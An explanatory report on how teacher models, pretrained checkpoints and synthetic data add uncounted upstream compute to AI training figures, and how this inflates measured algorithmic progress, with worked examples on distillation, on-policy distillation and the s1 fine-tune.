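# Counting teacher, pretraining and data compute when comparing how efficiently AI models are trained

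## What is counted when a new model reaches an old score with less compute?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers do to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Newer models keep reaching the test scores of older ones with less training compute, and researchers treat the size of this reduction as a measure of how fast training methods improve. Most call the reduction algorithmic progress, although better training data probably accounts for a good part of it.

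The apparent drop in the compute needed to reach an old score depends on what is counted. Many small models now learn from the outputs of a much larger model, start from weights that somebody else trained, or train on machine-generated text. These inputs also took compute to produce, and the usual figures leave out at least some of it.

Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, describe a mathematics model with one billion parameters that scores 94% on the 2026 AIME, a hard American school competition. They put its training compute at 1.71 × 10²¹ FLOP, ten to a thousand times less than models with matching scores used. Its training data included synthetic textbooks and lecture notes, machine rewrites of web pages, and millions of worked solutions, all produced with other models. The solutions were used for distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs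 of a teacher model.

### Training compute and the factor of six

A language model is a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the computer runs the model on some text to get predictions (the forward pass), then works back through the model to find how each weight should change to improve them (the backward pass). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule of thumb that many estimates still use:

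training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training compute is usually estimated as 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth observation data, explains the six. For each token, the forward pass uses 2 FLOP per weight, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. The backward pass uses 4 because it does two calculations of that size, one for the error signal that goes to the layer below and one for the correction to the weight. If a model trains on the same text several times, its tokens count toward D each time.

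For Limite, the rule gives 6 × 1.04 billion × 236 billion, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, for the main pretraining run. That leaves roughly 0.2 × 10²¹ FLOP of the reported total for all later stages, which is far too little to include training the models that generated its data.

The rule is rough because Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, and the part of attention's compute that grows with the length of text a model reads at once. They could ignore this attention compute because their models were wide relative to the length of their texts, but it matters for narrow models that read long texts. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds that ignoring embeddings skews estimates especially for small models, which usually win efficiency comparisons. For models that use only a fraction of their weights on each token, the rule counts only those active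 weights.

When a developer does not publish a model's parameter and token counts, analysts estimate its training compute from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its database of models, calculates that ImageGPT took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, based on 2,500 days on a V100 chip that can do 125 trillion FLOP per second, running at an assumed 30% of full speed. Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be in either direction. The best grade means within a factor of three, the middle one a factor of ten, and the worst a factor of about thirty. A twofold difference between two models may therefore be only estimation error.

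### Holding the score fixed

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared image classifiers by the compute needed to train them to a fixed score, much as computer scientists judge a sorting algorithm by the work it needs to finish the same job. They did this because accuracy gains are hard to compare over time. A rise from 89% to 94% and a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% are both five points, but the second is much more impressive. They trained later designs from scratch until each matched the score of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. They calculated the training compute for each design by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data. The most efficient design of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet.

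The method has two steps of arithmetic. Divide the old model's compute by the new model's, and the result is the compute-efficiency gain. Then convert the gain into a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for that score falls by half:

halving time = months elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(gain)

An eightfold reduction over 24 months in the compute needed to reach a given score is three halvings, so the halving time is 8 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports the same halving time for language models.

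To compare more than two models at a chosen score, analysts go through them in order of release, keep each one that used less compute than any before it, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The slope is the rate of progress. Very few models share exactly the same score, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) groups models into narrow bands of capability and fits a line only where a band has at least three models that set a new low for compute.

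Lines through so few points are fragile. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around five times less compute. Taken literally, that is an implausible gain of 5¹² per year, or over 200 million times. The estimated pace also depends on the score chosen. In a summary of its work on image classification, Epoch AI reports that the pace can vary about tenfold between an easy threshold and a hard one. Early models can reach an easy score with a bit more compute, so better methods seem to contribute little, but they may be unable to reach a hard score with almost any amount of compute.

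### What lies upstream

This arithmetic doesn't determine which operations belong in a model's total. Everyone includes direct compute, the FLOP used to update the weights of the model being compared during its own training run. Upstream compute is the compute used earlier or elsewhere on things the training run depends on. It has three main sources.

A new model may have learned from a teacher model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* recounts that Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models by distillation from a larger one, Behemoth. It took compute to train Behemoth and then to run it to produce the outputs the smaller models learned from.

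A new model can also start from a pretrained checkpoint, the saved weights of an earlier run. A company that downloads an open model such as Qwen2.5 and trains it a little further on its own documents supplies only the compute for that further training. Some models use both a checkpoint and a teacher. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, for example, began as Qwen2.5 checkpoints and were then trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

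The remaining source of compute is data. *It's All Training* (2026) estimates that producing the final version of its synthetic training corpus took about 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. It amortises this compute, meaning that it spreads the total over the four models trained on the corpus. The estimate is unusually transparent, but it excludes calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that supplied examples for training the helper models, and exploratory work, which used more chip time than producing the final corpus.

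An accounting boundary is the rule for which upstream compute an analyst adds to a model's total. Totals in Epoch AI's database include the pretraining of any base model that a developer built on, but not the generation of synthetic data. Fine-tuning compute is recorded in a separate column. Under this rule, a model's total includes the compute of a checkpoint it was built from but none of the compute of a model whose output it was trained on, even if it could gain similar abilities either way.

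Some analysts try to avoid the problem by removing distilled models from the data, as Ho and colleagues do in their main analysis. This removes only the known cases, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers often do not disclose whether they distilled a model. Even a leading model may have had a teacher. They think it possible that OpenAI's o3 learned in part from GPT-4.5. They also suspect that a wide range of recent models trained on synthetic text in undisclosed amounts.

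### Catching up and moving the frontier

How much it matters which compute is counted depends on the kind of progress being measured. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "algorithmic progress". Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the gain from better methods in the best capability attainable with a given compute budget.

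The fixed-score method measures catch-up progress from release dates, scores and compute estimates. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires a comparison with large models that nobody trained. For example, to know how much better the methods of 2019 were than those of 2012 at large scale, analysts would need results from an enormous model trained with the 2012 methods. Researchers usually train a series of smaller models with the older methods instead and extrapolate.

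Teacher models and synthetic data help developers catch up with the frontier far more than they advance it. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation then lets other developers get close to that model's abilities with much less compute, but, as an Epoch AI essay on software progress points out, it does not let a developer with the same 10²⁵ FLOP reach higher capabilities. *Keeping up with the GPTs* applies the same reasoning to competition between companies. Copying a rival's methods or training on its models' outputs mainly helps a company catch up, and it needs new methods or better data of its own to have a chance of getting ahead.

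Scher wants to keep distilled models in the catch-up data because developers will by default use existing models to train new ones. That seems right for estimating how soon a small group with access to the teacher could reproduce an existing capability. It seems wrong for estimating how much AI would improve if compute stopped growing, because the student can be trained with little compute only after a large run has produced the teacher.

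### How growing upstream compute changes the trend

The same Epoch AI essay describes the error in words: analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so the large model's missing compute turns up as an efficiency gain. A little algebra gives its size. Let u be a model's upstream compute divided by its direct compute. Then

full compute = direct compute × (1 + u)

and, in logarithms,

ln(full compute) = ln(direct compute) + ln(1 + u)

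Now follow the models that reach the old score from year to year. If a rate of decline means the yearly fall in the logarithm of compute, it follows that

measured rate of decline = full-count rate of decline + yearly increase in ln(1 + u)

If u is constant, the last term is zero. The measured rate would then be right even if every model's total were five times too low, because the same factor applies to the old model and the new one. The measured rate is too high if u rises and too low if u falls.

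Suppose an old model used 10²¹ FLOP and no upstream compute. Two years later, another model gets the same score with 10²⁰ FLOP of its own and 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP upstream, so u rises from 0 to 4.

| What the analyst counts | Old model | New model | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct compute only | 10²¹ | 10²⁰ | 10× | 7.2 months |
| Direct and upstream compute | 10²¹ | 5 × 10²⁰ | 2× | 24 months |

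In the formula, the measured rate of 1.15 per year is the sum of 0.35 from a real fall in total compute and 0.80 from the growth of upstream compute. Most of the apparent progress in this example therefore comes from moving work upstream, where it isn't counted.

The growth of u matters more than its size. For the yearly gain to stay equally inflated, 1 + u has to grow fivefold every two years, which takes u from 4 to 24 and then to 124. A field that switches once from training from scratch to learning from teachers, and then stays at u = 4, gets a single fivefold step. That step multiplies the apparent yearly gain by about 2.2 in a study that covers only the two years of the switch, but by less than 1.2 in a study that covers ten years. Short studies of recent models therefore need the most care. Small values of u hardly matter, because upstream compute worth a quarter of the direct run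 changes the gain by a factor of 1.25 at most, which is well within the error of even Epoch AI's best estimates.

The formula assumes that both counts compare the same models, which may not be true. The fixed-score method keeps whichever model used the least compute, so counting only direct compute favours models that rely on a lot of upstream compute. Suppose the example also included a third model, from the same month as the distilled one, that reached the score from scratch with 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The distilled model would set the record on direct compute, but the third model would set it on full compute, with a gain of 3.3× and a halving time of about 14 months. An analyst who only added upstream compute to the old list of record-holders would get a halving time of 24 months and understate progress. A full count has to choose the record-holders again, which also requires upstream figures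 for the models that missed the original list.

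## How much compute does a teacher add to a distilled model?

Counting the compute used to train and run a teacher can multiply a small student's total by more than twenty. The calculations below cover teachers that assign probabilities to text token by token. Some teachers instead write text that developers store as training data, and the compute used to produce that text counts as synthetic data compute.

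### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In ordinary pretraining, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a text. The target is a probability of 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for every other token. After the second "the" in "the cat sat on the mat", the token that came next is "mat". The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and here it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "mat". The average loss over a lot of text is the model's cross-entropy.

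Distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces that target with the teacher's probabilities. The teacher runs forward on a batch of text with its weights frozen. The student runs forward on the same text, and a backward pass then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. A teacher might give "mat" 0.80, "sofa" 0.15 and "roof" 0.05. From this one sentence the student learns that cats also sit on sofas and, less often, on roofs, which ordinary training would teach it only over many sentences. The loss at each position is

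distillation loss = −τ² × Σ p(a) × ln q(a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. The temperature τ controls how sharp both sets of probabilities are. A model's raw output is a score for each token, and dividing the scores by τ before converting them to probabilities flattens the result when τ is above 1. At τ = 2 the teacher's 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 become 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, so the less likely words carry more weight. The factor τ² makes up for the weaker training signal that flatter probabilities give.

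Many developers mix the two targets:

total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × distillation loss

Pure distillation has λ = 1. The choice of λ and τ can affect how good the student gets, but it hardly affects the compute used, because the teacher has to process every token the student trains on unless λ is zero.

### Two switches and four totals

*Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford, splits the compute of distillation into three terms. With the usual approximation of 2 FLOP per parameter per token for a forward pass and 6 for training, the equation is

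total compute = 6 × N_S × D_S + a × 2 × N_T × D_S + b × 6 × N_T × D_T

Here N_S is the student's number of parameters and D_S the number of tokens it trains on, while N_T and D_T are the same quantities for the teacher. The first term is the student's direct compute. The second is scoring, in which the teacher runs forward over the student's tokens without a backward pass. The third is the teacher's own pretraining. Setting the switches a and b to 0 or 1 gives four accounting boundaries. (The paper itself uses a more exact figure for the forward pass.)

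For example, a 1-billion-parameter student might train on 100 billion tokens and learn from a 10-billion-parameter teacher that trained on 200 billion tokens.

| What the total includes | a | b | Total FLOP | Multiple of direct compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student training | 0 | 0 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 1× |
| Student training and scoring | 1 | 0 | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 4.3× |
| Student training and teacher pretraining | 0 | 1 | 1.26 × 10²² | 21× |
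| All three | 1 | 1 | 1.46 × 10²² | 24× |

The top row applies to a developer who already has the teacher's scores, and the next row applies to one who has the teacher but needs to run it. Counting pretraining without scoring makes sense when a developer trains a teacher and stores its scores for many students. The last row gives the total compute for one teacher with one student. An analyst who counts only direct compute would overstate this model's efficiency gain over an undistilled one by a factor of 24.

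Dividing the equation by the student's direct compute shows what drives the multiple:

multiple = 1 + a × N_T ÷ (3 × N_S) + b × (N_T × D_T) ÷ (N_S × D_S)

The scoring term depends only on the relative size of the two models, so scoring with a teacher three times as large as its student doubles the total however long the student trains. The pretraining term shrinks as the student trains for longer. If the student in the example trained on 10 trillion tokens, the full multiple would be 4.5 instead of 24, and nearly all of the added compute would come from scoring. Developers often train small models on trillions of tokens, so omitting scoring can easily leave out more compute than omitting the teacher's pretraining.

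Researchers disagree on whether to count the teacher's compute. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) sets out two conventions, one that counts a teacher forward pass at every update and one that omits it because the teacher's scores were computed beforehand. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2026) compares training methods at equal compute and treats the teacher's compute as negligible for the same reason. But the teacher still has to compute those scores, and in the example, leaving this out would omit 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than three times the compute used to train the student itself. The omission is harmless when comparing two distillation methods that use the same stored scores, but it favours distillation when comparing it with ordinary training.

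### When a teacher pays for itself

Busbridge and colleagues tested whether distillation is worth its compute by training models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of C4, a collection of English web pages. They used pure distillation at τ = 1, having found that no other temperature gave better students and that mixing in the ordinary loss made little difference. Some runs paired six fixed teachers with students of many sizes and training lengths. Others fixed four students and varied the teacher. The researchers measured each student's cross-entropy on held-out text and fitted a formula of this shape:

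student loss = teacher loss + f × (A ÷ N_S^α + B ÷ D_S^β)^γ

The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more tokens. The factor f depends on the teacher's loss and how it compares with the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training. A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The formula omits the teacher's size and training data because, in these experiments, they affected the student only through the teacher's loss. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses, and the researchers used it to find the best use of a given budget under each of the four boundaries.

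If the compute budget includes training a teacher that will be used for only one student, ordinary training produces a better model of the same size than distillation does. At very large budgets, the two methods perform about equally well. Both results hold whether or not the budget also includes scoring.

If a teacher already exists, however, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training for the same compute, even counting the teacher's scoring, up to a compute level that grows with the student's size. In the paper's two examples, a student with 500 million parameters reaches a loss of 2.4 with about three quarters of the compute of ordinary training, and one with 10 billion reaches 2.2 with about half. The paper describes both figures as including teacher pretraining, but this contradicts its main result, so they probably include only scoring from the teacher's compute.

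The advantage runs out because distillation speeds up a student's learning without changing what a model of its size can represent. The teacher's probabilities carry more information per token than the next token alone, so the student approaches its limit sooner. A small student gets close to that limit after a fairly short run, and a teacher adds little from then on, while a large student takes longer to get there. Unless the teacher suits the student very well, the student also copies the teacher's errors and ends up slightly short of its limit.

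Busbridge and colleagues say that the result on teacher training should not be surprising, since otherwise training a teacher first and then distilling it would beat training directly on the data with the same compute. That is a sensible expectation but not a proof. Large models learn more from each token than small ones, so a large teacher could conceivably have passed on enough to make up for the compute used to train it, though it didn't in these experiments.

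The choice of which compute to count also affects which teacher is best. If only scoring counts, the best teacher is a small one trained for a very long time, because its pretraining is left out and its forward passes take little compute. If only pretraining counts, the best teacher has the usual compute-optimal balance of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. If both count, the best teacher is only a little larger than the student, at least for long runs. A developer counting all the compute would not train a 10-billion-parameter teacher just for the one student in the example above. Teachers that large exist because developers have other uses for them, so it is hard to say how much of their compute to attribute to any one student.

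### Stronger teachers and worse students

More teacher compute doesn't always help the student, because beyond some point a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues prove that it occurs in a simplified setting where both models learn a sum of many simple functions. The teacher can use the first m functions and the student the first n, and each model has a limit on the total size of its coefficients. As long as m is smaller than n, increasing m improves the student. Once m exceeds n, the teacher uses part of its limited total on functions the student doesn't have, so the parts the student can copy get smaller and the student's error eventually rises. The researchers saw the same pattern in small neural networks, including when they gave the teacher more data instead of more parameters. The gap is therefore a difference in how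 well the two models can learn, and size is only one cause of that difference.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, found the same effect on ordinary benchmarks. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens of educational web text, once without a teacher and once with each of 24 teachers. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens raised the student's average benchmark accuracy by 4.3%. A teacher of the same design trained on 300 billion tokens, with ten times the compute, raised it by only 2.8%. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion training tokens, smaller than the student and trained on less data, still raised it by 1.3%.

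Lu and Liu's results partly support the formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. The teacher's loss predicted how much the student gained on text like the training data, at least when the distillation loss had a high weight, but not on other kinds of text or on benchmarks. There, smaller teachers with more training sometimes worked better than larger ones with a lower loss. Lu and Liu also found that pure distillation was generally worse than a mixed loss, so Busbridge and colleagues may have understated what a well-tuned mixture can do.

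Lu and Liu do not count the teacher's compute, but they report enough ordinary training runs for a rough check. Extending the 1.7-billion-parameter model's ordinary training from 50 to 80 billion tokens takes about 3.1 × 10²⁰ more FLOP and lowers perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, from 12.2 to 11.5 on text like the training data, or about 6%. Distilling from the best of the 24 teachers lowered it by 4.3%, and scoring with that teacher took at least 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, not counting the teacher's own training. More ordinary training would therefore have lowered perplexity further with less compute.

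Teachers no larger than the student compare better because scoring with them takes little compute. A teacher the same size as the student, trained on 300 billion tokens, improved the student's perplexity on unfamiliar text by 7.6% and used 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for scoring. That is a good improvement for the compute if the teacher already exists. But the teacher is a better model than the student and takes just as much compute to run, so there seems to be little reason to want the student.

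### Distillation after pretraining

The scaling experiments cover a small part of what developers now do. Busbridge and colleagues measured cross-entropy on C4, a collection of web text. C4 does little to teach reasoning, and most of their models scored near chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. None of their teachers had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training rewards successful attempts. The results may not apply to images either. Earlier work in computer vision found that distillation works best over very long runs. Busbridge and colleagues found the opposite for language, and they could not say which of the many differences between the two set-ups was responsible.

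Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, tested distillation at the fine-tuning stage and measured electricity use instead of FLOP. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on instructions, mathematics and code. One version of each model learned from the original answers in the datasets, and another also learned from the stored token probabilities of a teacher with 32 billion parameters. They measured quality as the average share of the teacher's benchmark scores that the student reached.

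| Student | Energy, ordinary fine-tuning | Energy, distillation | Quality, ordinary fine-tuning | Quality, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.0 kWh | 16.9 kWh | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 7 billion | 19.5 kWh | 28.4 kWh | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 13 billion | 34.6 kWh | 42.5 kWh | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Distillation added 8 to 10 kWh for every student, whatever its size. This more than doubled the energy for the smallest model but barely improved it, and the two larger models performed worse than they did without a teacher. The totals exclude the teacher's pretraining. Lambert and Luccioni expect distillation to do better when several students or trial runs share the teacher's stored outputs. The comparison also depends on the dataset already containing good answers, which also took compute to produce. One of the datasets, OpenR1-Math-220k, consists of solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote.

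### Scoring the student's own text

In the methods so far, the student learns from text it did not write, so it is never shown what to do after its own mistakes. In a long chain of reasoning, one early mistake can make every later step wrong. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the teacher score text the student wrote. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the recent models whose developers used it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the scaling results above concern existing text, so they do not show how well on-policy distillation works.

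Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, describes the procedure. The student writes an answer to a problem. The teacher reads the answer in a single forward pass, which yields the probability it would have given to each token that the student chose. Each token then gets a penalty:

penalty = ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability)

The penalty, averaged over the tokens the student samples, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty for that token is ln 50, or about 3.9. A training update then makes heavily penalised tokens less likely.

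In one example, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The words that begin this wrong line of reasoning get high penalties. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty, because it follows predictably from what came before. Reinforcement learning would give the whole answer a single score. Feedback on every token is meant to let the student learn from far fewer attempts.

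Each attempt costs more, however. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) uses a simple formula for the compute, which for text that the student has written comes to

FLOP per token = 6 × N_S + 2 × N_S + 2 × N_T

for the student's training, the student's writing and the teacher's scoring. With an 8-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the student's share and the teacher's share are both 64 billion FLOP per token. Leaving out the teacher would halve the apparent cost.

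### What the reported savings count

Thinking Machines Lab reports that on-policy distillation needs 9 to 30 times less compute than further fine-tuning on text written by a teacher. The student, Qwen3-8B-Base, had already trained on 400,000 such examples and scored 60% on the 2024 AIME. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70%, using 8.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the student and 8.4 × 10¹⁹ for the teacher. The company extrapolated from its fine-tuning runs to estimate that reaching 70% by fine-tuning would take about 2 million examples.

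The figure is 9 if the fine-tuning examples already exist and 30 if the compute to write them is included. Both figures leave out the first 400,000 examples, which the two routes share. The company reports the compute for that stage separately, so it is easy to add back.

| What the comparison counts | Further fine-tuning (FLOP) | On-policy distillation (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 60% to 70%, examples free | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 9× |
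| From 60% to 70%, examples charged | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 30× |
| From the base model, examples free | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.4× |
| From the base model, examples charged | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 4.4× |

The published range is right for a developer who already has the 60% model and wants ten more points. A developer who starts from the base model would cut compute by a factor of about four. However, Thinking Machines Lab calculated the teacher's compute as if it had 32 billion parameters, but used a teacher with 8 billion because it worked slightly better. Counting the smaller model's compute instead would raise the 9× figure to about 15×.

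None of these figures includes the compute used to train the teacher. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on just 1 trillion tokens would take 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, over a thousand times the compute of the on-policy run. Both routes in the table rely on a teacher, so adding that amount to each would shrink the saving to a few per cent. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, so in a comparison with it, the teacher's training would count only towards distillation. The company's comparison with reinforcement learning uses GPU hours from the Qwen3 report and leaves out the teacher's training.

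*Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) has a similar spread. It compares two ways of bringing a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to the same AIME score, with a Qwen3 model of that size as the teacher. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text took 1.17 × 10²¹ FLOP, 24 times as much as the 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for on-policy distillation. About half of the fine-tuning compute was used to generate the text, so with a ready-made dataset fine-tuning would take about 12 times as much. These figures also exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

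### Distillation against reinforcement learning

A fair test has to train the same student with and without a teacher and count the same operations. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen3 students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it uses, has the model write several answers to each problem and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. For each token generated, the paper counts 10 FLOP per student parameter for both GRPO and on-policy distillation (OPD), plus 2 FLOP per teacher parameter for OPD. It does not count the compute used to train the teacher.

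Even on these terms, distilling from a ready-made teacher was generally less efficient than GRPO. On programming problems, a student with 4 billion parameters reached 46.4% accuracy after 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of GRPO. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, it peaked at 28.7% after 6.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GRPO also did better on problems that the student almost never solved and the teacher usually did, where feedback on every token should help most. Part of the reason is that distilled students wrote longer and longer answers, so each training step took more compute. Distillation from a ready-made teacher did better than GRPO only when the student wrote one answer per problem instead of eight, and then only in mathematics.

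This seems at odds with the large savings that Thinking Machines Lab reports, but the company did not run reinforcement learning itself and took that figure from another team's model. Liu and colleagues controlled the comparison much better. However, scores in their main mathematics tests stayed below 40%, so their results don't rule out that a teacher helps more when the student is already strong. They also tested only the basic form of on-policy distillation, and newer variants may do better.

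A copy of the student that had already been trained with GRPO worked very well as a teacher. Distilling from it took 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match its score in mathematics, while GRPO took 1.01 × 10¹⁹, about 50 times as much. Part of the difference is that distillation used one answer per problem and GRPO used eight. When both use eight, GRPO takes 6 times as much compute. But the teacher is the product of the GRPO run that distillation is supposed to replace. With that run included, distillation takes about 2% more compute than GRPO alone and yields a model that the developer already had. Liu and colleagues point this out.

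A teacher of a different size avoids this problem. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes with GRPO and used each as a teacher for students of every size. When a small teacher scored a larger student's answers, the student always ended up better than its teacher. A developer could therefore run reinforcement learning once on a small model and use it to teach larger ones. However, a 14-billion-parameter student peaked at 77.7% accuracy with the smallest teacher and at 87.3% with a teacher of its own size, which was about what direct reinforcement learning achieved. The paper does not compare the compute used by distillation and direct reinforcement learning. It also reports a capacity gap between small students and large teachers. A 0.5-billion-parameter student peaked at 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter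 teacher, but at only 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

Distillation saves compute when it merges several specialists, even with the teachers' reinforcement learning counted in full. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on code, using 1.07 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. They then distilled both into a fresh copy, with each specialist scoring the answers in its own subject. Distillation added about 5% to the compute, and the merged model matched both specialists. The whole procedure needed 42% less compute than training one model on both subjects together to the same performance. With four subjects, the saving was 32%. Some of the saving may come from tuning each specialist's training separately, which is harder to do in joint training. All the models started from the same pretrained checkpoint, and the comparison excludes the compute used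 to train it.

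## How much of a fine-tuned model's compute lies in its pretrained checkpoint?

When a developer fine-tunes a pretrained checkpoint, more than 99% of the compute behind the finished model usually lies in the checkpoint. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Each token takes as much compute as in pretraining, about 6 FLOP per parameter, so fine-tuning is cheap only because it uses far fewer tokens. If D_P is the number of tokens processed in pretraining and D_F the number in fine-tuning, the size of the model cancels out:

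total compute ÷ direct compute = 1 + D_P ÷ D_F

A few tokens are enough because the saved weights already hold most of what the model needs, such as grammar, facts and common patterns of argument. A run from scratch starts with random weights and has to learn all of this. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA, 2024) measured this head start by training models with about 8 billion parameters on 1.8 billion tokens each. A model that started with random weights ended with a perplexity of 52 on held-out text, while one cut from an already trained 15-billion-parameter model reached 7.8.

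Developers also use checkpoints for continued pretraining, which continues next-token training on much more text than fine-tuning uses, often in a new language or subject. Suppose a developer trains a checkpoint with 32.5 billion parameters, already pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, on another 100 billion tokens of legal text. The direct compute is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is a large run by most standards, but pretraining the checkpoint took 180 times as much.

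### A reasoning model for tens of dollars

The best-known cheap fine-tune is s1, a reasoning model from early 2025. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Press reports put the cost in the tens of dollars, which fits a rental price of a few dollars per chip-hour. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers also made the model continue reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped, which adds inference compute but no training compute.

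Two estimates of the fine-tuning run's compute differ by about a factor of two. The first uses chip time. Sixteen H100s running for 26 minutes give about 25,000 chip-seconds, and each chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at an assumed 40% of full speed the run took about 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The second uses the standard rule of 6 × parameters × training tokens. The model trained five times on a dataset of 4.7 million tokens, which gives 6 × 32.5 billion × 23.5 million, or 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The first estimate is too high if the chips ran at less than 40% of full speed. The second leaves out part of attention's compute, which matters for long chains of reasoning.

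Both estimates of the fine-tuning compute are tiny compared with the compute used to pretrain the checkpoint. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens of pretraining, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with 32.5 billion parameters. The fine-tuning run is therefore about one part in 350,000 of the total by the hardware estimate, and one part in 770,000 by the token count. At $3 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning cost about $20, and pretraining at the same price per FLOP would have cost about $7 million.

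The headline figure also leaves out the compute used to make the dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini answer 59,029 questions, with an average of 3,600 tokens of reasoning each, before they chose the final 1,000. Google has not published Gemini's size, but even a model the size of s1 would have needed about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to generate that much text, which is more than the fine-tuning itself used. The selection mattered, because training on 1,000 examples chosen at random gave a score of only 36.7%.

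Muennighoff and colleagues think the ability to reason was already in the checkpoint and fine-tuning merely activated it. One of their comparisons supports this. Training on all 59,000 examples instead of 1,000 took 394 chip-hours instead of 7 and raised the AIME score from 50% to 53.3%, or one more problem out of 30. If most of the ability had come from the examples, 59 times as many should have helped more. But training on random examples gave a poor result, so the content of the examples still matters and the checkpoint cannot be the whole explanation.

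Other cheap reasoning models split their compute similarly between pretraining and fine-tuning. LIMO, trained on 817 examples, and Sky-T1, trained on 17,000 and advertised with a $450 budget, also started from Qwen2.5 checkpoints. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for its distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 72.6% on the same test. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of distillation. One pass over them with a 32.5-billion-parameter model takes 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, still only 1/4,500 of the checkpoint's compute.

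An analyst who counted only direct compute would record about 800 times less compute for s1 than for ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. A database that also counts the base model's pretraining, as Epoch AI's does, would record 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for s1. Better training methods don't explain a difference that large.

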